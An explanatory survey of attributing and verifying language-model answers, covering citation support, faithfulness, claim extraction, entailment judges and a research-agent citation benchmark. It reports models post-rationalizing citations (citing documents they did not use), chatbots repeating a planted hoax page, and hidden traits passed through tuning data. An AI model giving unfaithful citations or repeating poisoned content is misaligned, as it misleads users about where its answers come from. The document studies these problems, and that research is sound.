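# Attributing and verifying language model answers: retrieved documents, tuning data, outside references and training data

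## What it means to attribute or verify an answer

A large language model writes an answer one fragment of a word at a time, by picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The prose is equally fluent whether the content is right or wrong, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to check it. Many products attach citations for this purpose. A citation can mean that a page agrees with the sentence, that the sentence came from the page, or that the page's writer deserves credit. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) distinguishes these as the verification, provenance and credit functions of scholarly citation, and observes that work on language models has dealt almost entirely with verification.

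Attributing an answer means naming a source for it, and verifying it means establishing whether it is correct. Two research fields use the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. Researchers in one field look for a document that supports what a model wrote, while those in the other look for the training examples that led the model to write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common vocabulary for both.

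### How an answer comes about

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) so that it predicts each next word better. This training does not check whether the text is true. In *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) trace invented facts partly to this, because the text contains falsehoods and contradictions, and training rewards the model for predicting them. The knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge (*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, 2026). The weights have no labels linking a fact to the documents it came from.

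Developers then tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of material: example conversations to imitate, pairs of answers with a preference between them, and tasks that a program can grade. For the largest OLMo 2 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports about 4.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining data, 34 billion from a "mid-training" stage, and 1.6 billion of tuning data. Tuning data is roughly one part in three thousand of what the model learned from.

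Many systems then add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the system receives a question, software searches the web or a private collection and puts the passages it finds, called retrieved documents, in the model's input along with the question. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and the model can draw on both the weights and the retrieved documents. A sentence in the answer does not show which of them it came from.

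Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the whole process as a conditional probability,

$$P(y \mid x, E, M, T, \theta)$$

which is the chance of an answer *y* given the prompt *x*, any external context *E* (such as retrieved documents), the model *M*, its training set *T*, and the parameters θ that training produced. Without retrieval, *E* is empty. To ask where an answer came from is to ask about *E* and *T*. Whether the answer is true depends on nothing in the expression except *y* itself, together with the state of the world.

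Systems also differ in when they add citations. Li and colleagues distinguish systems in which the model writes references from its own weights, systems that retrieve first and answer from the results, and systems that answer first and then search for pages to cite. References written from the weights may not exist. In one test that Li and colleagues report, only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested were real. A page found after the answer was written may support it, but the model did not have that page in its input when it wrote the answer.

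### One claim, four questions

OLMoTrace is a tool that searches a model's training data for passages identical to parts of its answer. Liu and colleagues demonstrate it on an OLMo answer that says, in nearly these words, that the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair. An assistant with web search might make the same claim and link to a page about Seattle landmarks.

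Checking whether a linked page supports a claim requires only the page and the claim. If the claim is that a tower was built for a city's 1962 fair, a page that explains this supports it, but a page that gives only the tower's height and ticket price does not, however reputable the publisher.

Whether the claim is true depends on facts about Seattle, and the linked page is only one piece of evidence. Independent records easily settle the question here. The fair's chairman came up with the idea for the tower, and the tower and the fair both opened on April 21, 1962.

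Finding out whether the model used the page requires comparing its answer with what it would have written without the page in its input, rather than reading the page more closely. For a fact this famous, the model would very probably have written the same sentence.

Attributing an answer can mean identifying where the model learned it. For OLMo, one tool finds training documents that contain exact stretches of the answer's wording, and displays up to ten for each stretch. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a document as a cause of the answer, or even as supporting evidence for it. There may be no single origin, since Worledge and colleagues question whether any one source in so large a corpus noticeably affects what the model writes. However, they also cite earlier work in which a small number of training documents accounted for most of the influence on an answer.

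### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues call an attribution corroborative if it names a source that supports the claim, whether or not the model ever saw that source. A contributive attribution names a source that helped cause the model to produce the claim, whether or not the source supports it. The same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it, but the sources that helped cause it depend on the model, so two models can give identical answers for different reasons.

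One definition covers both. Let *Z* be a set of claims and *D* the body of sources under consideration. An evaluator *v* is a function that gives each pair of claim *z* and source *s* a score, and α is a cutoff. The attribution set is then

$$A = \{(z, s) \in Z \times D : v(z, s) \ge \alpha\}$$

or, in words, every pair of claim and source, drawn from the chosen claims and the chosen body of sources, whose score reaches the cutoff. (In the original, *z* can be any stretch of an answer, taken together with the question that prompted it; a claim that someone can judge on its own is the convenient case.)

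In the Space Needle example, *Z* contains the single claim and *D* contains the linked page. The evaluator returns 1 if the claim follows from the page's text and 0 if it doesn't, and the cutoff is 1. The attribution set then contains the claim and page as a pair if the citation is good, and is empty otherwise. The same formula applies to other questions if we change the sources or the evaluator.

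| Body of sources | What the evaluator measures | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page | Whether the claim follows from the text | Does the citation support the claim? |
| Trusted outside references | Whether the claim follows from the text | Is the claim true, as far as the references can show? |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the answer changes when a document leaves the input | Did the model use the document? |
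| Tuning data or pretraining data | Whether the answer changes when an example leaves the training set | Where did the model learn the claim? |
| Pretraining data | Whether the same words occur in the text | Could the model have met this wording in training? |

The first two rows use the same evaluator, so the difference between "supported" and "true" lies entirely in the choice of sources. Worledge and colleagues explicitly assume that if the references are current, trustworthy and free of contradictions, a single supporting source is enough to take a claim as true. If no source supports the claim, it may be false, or the references may not cover it, which is why they also want an evaluator that detects contradiction.

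Changing only the evaluator can matter just as much. A page that debunks popular beliefs about Seattle might quote the Space Needle sentence in full in order to deny it. That page passes a test for identical wording but fails a test of whether the claim follows from the text. A page that makes the same claim in different words fails the first test and passes the second.

Contributive evaluators compare how a model behaves with how it would behave if it had been trained without source *s*. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways of measuring the difference. One uses the change in loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the words of the answer. The other compares what the answers mean. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model retrained without the source answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the original figure no longer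 follows from the new answer. If the retrained model answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the content is unchanged. A loss-based measure cannot distinguish these cases. Existing methods use loss, and Worledge and colleagues knew of none for large language models that compared meanings.

Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so researchers use influence scores, which estimate the effect of removing a training example. The effect of a retrieved document is much easier to test, because anyone who controls the input can delete a passage and run the model again. The formal definition of a contributive attribution covers only training sources, but an appendix extends the framework to text in the prompt.

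### The "According to P" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe an older and simpler form of the evaluator in the table's first two rows. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, they ask whether an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is one or more passages that the system has identified as its source and *s* is the statement being tested.

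A hearer must be able to interpret the statement without the surrounding conversation, knowing only when it was made. "It was built for the 1962 World's Fair" does not qualify until "it" is replaced with "the Space Needle". The passage need not contain the statement's wording. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The passage supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the hearer has to calculate his age from the dates. One difficulty in judging support is deciding how much inference of this kind to allow.

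Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid calling statements factual. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, so a statement can pass the test with any source *P*, even a hoax.

### Supported, true, used and influential

In February 2026 a BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. According to the account that Schneier reproduces in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classes the episode as an AI incident. The page supports the claim that Germain ranks first, so an answer can correctly attribute the claim to the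 page even though the claim is false. Despite Schneier's title, the page almost certainly reached the answers through retrieval, since training a new model takes far longer than a day.

The hot dog hoax was harmless, but another concerned medicine. Researchers invented a disease, bixonimania, and in early 2024 published two blog posts and two preprints about it under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Smithsonian Magazine reported that chatbots later presented the disease as real.

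A true claim can also have a citation that doesn't support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites two retrieved documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, while the other praises Berlin's night-life, which gives a reader no reason to believe the answer.

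The document that names the capital supports the answer, but the model may not have used it. A model that already has the fact in its weights can write "Berlin" and then cite a passage that agrees, in which case the citation is post-rationalized. The text is the same either way, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the model used the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

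Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a controlled version on a much smaller model and got a lower figure, around one citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, left the Ledger article in place, and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. This is good evidence that matching words can steer a citation, but it doesn't by itself prove that the answer came from the weights.

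When an answer is a famous fact, it is hard to tell whether the model used the document it cites, because it may have learned the fact in training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the causal role of cited documents as a critical assumption that nobody has verified. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing methods for tracing an answer to passages in the input fail when those passages repeat information already stored in the model's weights. The Space Needle claim is probably such a fact, so it is easy to produce a citation that supports it but hard to show that the cited document influenced the answer.

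The same split appears in training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of finding where a model learned a fact. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by shared keywords, was better at finding passages that state the fact. The paper's own method, which estimates influence from the model's internal response to each passage, was better at finding passages that changed the model's predictions. Many of these passages never stated the fact and only reinforced what the model tended to predict about common names, entities or kinds of relation. A page about the Eiffel Tower and the Paris fair of 1889 might affect the Space Needle claim in this way, by making the model more likely to write "built for a world's fair" about a tower. However, the gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed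 as models grew and trained on more text.

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then tune a second model on those numbers alone. The second model sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. The paper's title ties the effect to LoRA, a form of tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, so the effect may be narrow. Where it does occur, a person checking the tuning data for suspicious content would find only numbers.

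Worledge and colleagues point out that deleting influential but unrelated examples may not change the meaning of a bad answer. A developer trying to repair a model therefore wants to find examples that both influenced a false claim and support it.

### Who can run which check

A reader can use the answer, its links and the rest of the web to judge whether a cited page supports a claim and, with some work, whether the claim is true. But readers can rarely find out whether the model used the page, because they usually cannot see everything the system retrieved or rerun the same input with one passage removed.

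The deployer, the company or person running the system, can do both. Silvello regards citing retrieved material as the most tractable part of the problem because the sources are available when the model writes the answer. Outsiders can also do both when a model's weights are downloadable, and Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole experiment on such models with free computing time.

Tracing an answer to pretraining data requires access to that data, which for most commercial models only the developer has. Many developers publish a model's weights but keep its training text private. OLMo 2 is an exception. With *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the model's full training data, weights and code, along with thousands of checkpoints saved during training, which gives outsiders nearly the same access as a developer. Tuning data stays with whoever did the tuning. A hospital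 that tunes a downloaded model on its own records can search those records for an answer's origin, even if it cannot search the pretraining data.

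## Splitting an answer into claims and judging support

Answers run to paragraphs and mix facts with opinions and advice, so a checker has to find the claims before judging whether a text supports them. Checking an answer against any text, whether a cited page, an outside reference or a training document, involves six steps: selecting the sentences that can be checked, splitting them into claims, rewriting each claim so that it stands alone, choosing a passage to compare it with, judging whether the passage supports it, and combining the verdicts.

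### A two-sentence answer

Suppose an assistant writes: "France is a beautiful country in Europe. As of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses nearly the same text to compare ways of splitting an answer into claims.

The first step is to remove the parts of a sentence that no source can verify, such as a description of France as beautiful, and keep the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, which uses a language model to do this for every sentence. They tested it on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, where human annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of sentences. An older method, DnD, extracted claims from nearly every sentence and recognized fewer than 3% of those that contained none. *DecMetrics* (2025) points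 out that such a method can penalize an answer for its hypothetical examples. Selecting too strictly, on the other hand, misses facts. Claims extracted by a third method, VeriScore, covered 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify.

Two facts remain, France's location and its population, and the population figure has a date and excludes the overseas departments. Some tools split text as finely as possible. RefChecker turns it into triples of subject, relation and object, so one triple gives France's population as 64.5 million, while the date and the exclusion go into separate triples. If a page gives a larger total because it counts the overseas departments, the figure in the first triple looks wrong, although the original sentence was correct.

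Splitting too coarsely hides errors. Suppose the page gives 64.5 million as the figure for 2025. A judge that reads both sentences as a single claim finds nearly everything confirmed and may overlook the mismatch in the year. If it notices, it rejects the whole claim without showing which part failed. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger try to avoid both problems. Their judge reads the population figure together with its date and exclusion but identifies the faulty part, and the score counts each part separately. On 157 short biographies, this reduced the average gap between automatic and human scores from 9–10 percentage points to about 8.

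The choice of unit can change the final score a great deal. If the only error in the France answer is the year, the answer scores 75% when the unit is each of its four parts (location, population, date and exclusion), 50% when it is the sentence, and zero when it is the whole answer. A published percentage of supported claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit. There is also no natural smallest unit. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a claim about California's plastic bag ban could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists".

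Splitting claims more finely does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on ClearFacts, a benchmark of short claims and source texts that Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled in *Verifying the Verifiers*. A large open-weight model scored 87.6 out of 100 when it judged each claim whole, but at most 83.5 when it split the claim first. The score fell mainly because one rejected part made the whole claim count as unsupported. If a judge accepts 95% of supported parts and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a fully supported four-part claim only 81% of the time.

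For longer texts, checking each sentence separately seems to help. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compared news articles with summaries several sentences long, 57 of which contained something unsupported. One model that judged each summary whole caught 21 of the 57. The paper's own system, which combines several models and can check a summary sentence by sentence, caught 33. Checking one sentence at a time accounted for about half of the cases that the system got right and the single model got wrong. However, 57 is a small number, and Hobbs and Hinson sell the system. It seems sensible to split a paragraph into sentences, and to split a sentence further only when someone needs to know which part failed.

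### Rewriting the claim and choosing the passage

In the France answer, "it" has to become "France". Missing context is often harder to spot than a pronoun. For example, a sentence might describe someone called Miller as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim is only that people have described Miller as an architect, a page about a John Miller who designs buildings will support it.

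Metropolitansky and Larson test a rewritten claim by adding back all the missing context, searching for evidence again, and seeing whether the verdict or the evidence behind it changes. Neither changed for about 80% of Claimify's claims, but the rest were missing context that mattered. Rewriting can also add errors. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the sentences they came from. Claimify leaves out a sentence when readers would probably disagree about what it means. A checker should record such sentences as unchecked, since nobody has shown that they are supported.

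Search software usually selects passages whose overall meaning resembles the claim's. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that these passages may not support the claim even when they cover the same topic. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. Similarity is good enough for a shortlist, and Liu, Thoma and Rettinger retrieved ten passages for each claim before judging support.

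Cutting a passage out of its page can also change its meaning. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a judge model in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* to check excerpts made by two automated research tools against the full pages. The pages did not fully support 4% of one tool's excerpts and 6% of the other's.

### Human, small-model and large-model judges

Human judgment is the standard for checking support, but people are slow and do not always agree. Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students classify 50 sentences from an AI-written report or its equivalent by whether and how the citations failed, with two students labeling each sentence. Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disagreements, and a judge built on GPT-5 mini matched the resulting labels 76% of the time, choosing from six options.

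Small entailment models need less compute and are trained only to decide whether a claim follows from a text. The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50. MiniCheck, an entailment model with 7 billion parameters, scores 77.4. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with only 1 billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict, and it scored 78.1. Without the rationale, the score was 57.5.

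Rao and colleagues also report beating MiniCheck by nearly 15 points on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but this result looks doubtful. They report a score of 50.0 for MiniCheck, no better than guessing, whereas Seo and colleagues measured 89.8 on a cleaned sample of 89 SciFact claims. The two groups used different scoring formulas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In mid-November 2026, nimble-v4-max had the top published score on LLM-AggreFact, 79.5. It is one of several new "decision models", which return a probability instead of text. GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose model, also scored 79.5. The top five published systems were within a point of each other, and the margin of error was about one point either way, so the scores don't reliably rank them.

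A large general-purpose model can judge support with only instructions. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to compare the facts, numbers and dates in a claim with the source, then return 1 if the source supports them and 0 if it contradicts them, omits them or leaves doubt. They calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the instructions, 11 of the 12 large models they tested improved. The best, OpenAI's o1, scored 88.7 on ClearFacts, against 81.2 for MiniCheck. Small models are still useful because running a large one on every claim is expensive.

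Judges with similar scores can make different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson ran their three component models separately on 2,992 claims:

| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

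The decision models miss about a third of unsupported claims. The general-purpose model misses a fifth, but it also rejects a fifth of the supported ones. Someone looking for rare and dangerous errors would probably prefer the general-purpose model, even though they would have more rejected claims to review.

Onweller and colleagues mention three known biases of large judges: favoring an answer for its position in a list, favoring longer text, and favoring the judge's own output. The last is a good reason not to let a model check its own answers. The software around a judge can also fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains it, the program counted every wrong answer as right, and the researchers noticed only because a small model appeared to have made no initial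 errors. A search for "supported" would likewise match "unsupported".

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these scores are reliable only if the human labels are correct. To check such labels, Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four large models judge them. Where a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three further judges accepted, the researchers examined the example themselves. They found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the verdict depended on knowing that "the Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Others depended on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3".

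Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth. It had been ahead of o1 and ended up four points behind. But this cleaning method may favor large models, because the researchers reviewed only examples where a large model's judgment differed from the label. They excluded the four screening models from the ranking, but other large models may well make similar judgments.

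The ambiguous examples also show that people who label claims by hand need a rule for how much background knowledge and rounding to allow. They also need a third option for claims that the rule doesn't settle.

### Common failures

Some errors come from the text given to the judge. Onweller and colleagues shortened each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, when they tested whether it covered a claim's topic. A judge of support working from such an excerpt would miss any evidence further down the page. Long sources cause errors even when the judge receives them in full. The first decision model in the table scored 80 on documents of under 200 words and 75 on those of 800 words or more.

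A strict judge rejects claims that fairly reword the source. For example, on a set of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore passed 71% of the supported ones, while one of its component models passed 88% on its own. A lenient judge may pass a claim just because it repeats the source's words. Rao and colleagues found this error more often after they trained their model with simple rewards for correct verdicts and proper formatting.

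Small judges are particularly weak at arithmetic. In the earlier George Harrison example, a reader had to subtract one date from another to find his age. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims that require calculation, half of them false. Their model got 52% right and MiniCheck 51%, barely better than guessing. Training on more scientific and arithmetic examples raised their model to 61%. Comparing the numbers in the claim with those in the source is not a good substitute. GauntletScore's rule for doing so rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

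Other claims need two passages. One page may name a film's director and another may give the director's birthplace. A judge that checks each page separately will reject the claim that a director born in Lyon made the film, because neither page supports it alone. On Hover, a benchmark of claims that combine facts in this way, the small model MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 scored 85.3. Seo and colleagues narrowed the gap by linking facts across Wikipedia pages to make 25,200 training examples. Training on these raised another small model's score from 75.6 to 81.0.

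Hirsch and colleagues address this by first having a model extract every span of text that might support the claim. Software confirms that each span appears word for word in the input, and the judge then reads all the spans together.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good judge can raise mostly false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, the sources support 950. The judge passes 90% of the supported claims and flags 80% of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, well above the best average on LLM-AggreFact, yet it flags 95 supported claims and only 40 unsupported ones.

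| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are real failures. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms distort an estimated rate more as failures become rarer. The judge is still useful for finding errors, since a reviewer can read 135 claims instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 failures.

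Real data can look much like this. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, 92% of the claims are supported. Hobbs and Hinson's figures imply that GauntletScore flagged about 3,430 of its 16,371 claims, and that roughly a third of those flags were real failures.

### Correcting the rate with hand-labelled claims

A sample of hand-labelled claims shows how often the judge errs in each direction. Let θ be the true share of supported claims and *p* the share of all claims that the judge passes. Let *q*₁ be the share of supported claims that it passes, and *q*₀ the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The claims that pass are either supported claims that the judge recognized or unsupported claims that it missed, so

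$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ to obtain the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula also used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the hypothetical batch, this gives (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.665 / 0.7 = 0.95, the correct share.

In practice, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are also estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen claims of the same kind and find about 190 supported and ten unsupported. A simplified version of the formula gives a corrected share of 95%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. In this case, ignoring the judge and using only the share of supported claims in the hand-labelled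 sample gives a more precise estimate of 95%, plus or minus 3 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is better. The figures here assume that the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, that there are many hand labels, and that the judge can read an unlimited number of further claims. By their formula, a judge with 90% accuracy is then worth using only if the true share of supported claims is between about 17% and 83%. If the true share is 95%, the judge needs about 96% accuracy. So when unsupported claims are rare, a judge is usually more useful for finding them than for estimating how common they are.

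A method called PPI++ combines the hand labels with the judge's verdicts. It starts from the pass rate according to the hand labels and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full batch and on the labelled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that PPI++ performs better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge is poor.

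The correction can also fail if someone measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Fiedler had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The quantity *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one such comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

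No formula can correct for a judge that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 23 defects where an automated judge had reported none, and the correction recovered none of them. Someone needs to read a sample of the claims that passed before trusting a low flag rate.

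## Checking an answer against the documents it cites

How often a cited page supports the claim next to it depends partly on how the system attached the citations.

### Three ways to attach citations

Many systems number the retrieved documents and tell the model to write a number after each statement, so it produces text and citations in a single pass. This is efficient, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it relies on the model handling the citation format precisely. Other systems add citations in a second pass, after the model has finished the answer. A third group selects passages first, then has the model write each sentence from the passages chosen for that sentence.

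Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly on the same small model. They measured coverage, the share of sources on a reference list that appear in the response, and correctness, which also penalizes wrong citations. On ALCE, a benchmark described below, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, while the corresponding method of citing while writing reached 37% and 21%. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims, citing while writing had higher correctness (94% against 77%) but lower coverage (27% against 74%). They therefore recommend citing afterwards in most high-stakes work, and citing while writing when each citation has to be right.

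The evidence for this advice is weak. The elaborate methods differ in much more than when they add citations, and when both approaches used the same basic retrieval, correctness on ALCE was nearly equal (34% for citing afterwards, 32% for citing while writing). The paper also concludes that retrieval improves every approach on every dataset, but one method of citing afterwards scored 88% on ALCE without retrieval and 34% with it, a drop the paper doesn't explain.

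Whether the model was given the documents before it wrote seems to matter more. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had ChatGPT answer from its weights alone, then attached the best-matching retrieved passage to each statement. On one set of factual questions, these answers were almost as accurate as those written from documents, but the citations fully supported only 27% of statements, compared with 74% when the model wrote from the documents and cited as it went. Many of the answers written from weights alone were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage.

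A second pass works better when the model wrote the answer from the documents. In *MegaMem* (2026), the model writes from a fixed set of retrieved documents, and a separate step then lists only those that support the answer. This cut the average list from 5.00 documents to 2.31 and left answer quality unchanged. But a second pass can add bad citations. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), an answer about an electrical circuit correctly cited the moment in a video when an oscilloscope showed the current. The second pass added citations to the video's introduction, which the paper calls "Citation Salad".

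Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) developed the approach of selecting passages before writing in *Attribute First, then Generate*. The model copies out relevant spans from the sources, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time. Software discards any span it cannot find word for word in the source. On long-form questions, a system that cited whole documents while writing cited about 2,150 tokens of text per sentence and left 27% of sentences without a citation. Selecting passages first reduced the cited text to 65 tokens per sentence and left no sentence uncited. The share of sentences a judge model rated as supported rose from 50% to 79%.

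On summaries of several news articles, however, that share fell from 89% to 80%. The shorter citations may explain part of the fall, since a judge that reads a whole article has more chances to find support than one that reads a sentence. But they also cut human readers' fact-checking time by more than half. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) extends the idea by merging claims that state the same fact in different documents, so that one citation can point to several sources.

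### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues released ALCE in 2023. It was the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically, and later work still uses its two measures, citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

Let $C_i$ be the passages cited for statement $s_i$, and let $\phi(\text{text}, s)$ be the verdict of an entailment model: 1 if *s* follows from the text and 0 otherwise. A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and

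$$\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$$

where the model reads all the cited passages together. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over statements and precision over citations.

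Suppose an answer about the Space Needle has four sentences and five citations, to pages A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. | A: this fact. B: only the tower's height and ticket price. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The tower and the fair opened on the same day. | C: the tower's opening date. D: the fair's opening date. | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
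| The fair's chairman came up with the idea for the tower. | E: a biography of the chairman that omits the tower. | 0 | E: 0 |
| The tower is in Seattle. | No citation. | 0 | None |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The last two sentences lower the recall even though they are true.

The precision rule handles partial support badly. If page B said that the tower was built for a fair but omitted the year, a human judge would probably give it some credit. ALCE would still count it as irrelevant, because page A alone is enough. A bad citation can also lower the score of a good one. If page D lacked the fair's opening date, the second sentence would fail and page C would lose its point too. That one change would lower recall to 25% and precision to 20%.

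ALCE's automatic verdicts agreed with human annotators 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. The scores become less reliable when a system optimizes for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Recall rose by almost 9 points on the automatic measure but by less than 5 in human judgments. A system can also get nearly perfect scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE separately measures whether an answer is fluent and correct.

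### Fourteen models as research agents

In a deep research agent, a model searches the web many times and writes a report with citations. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published a test of 14 models in this role, using a pool of 130 questions from two research benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their citations without using a model. Software then fetched the cited pages. The three checks on each pair were whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence.

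A cited page can be relevant to a claim, and so pass the second test, but fail the third because it contradicts the claim. In a follow-up paper from the same group at PwC, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The cited calculus textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

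| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
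| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
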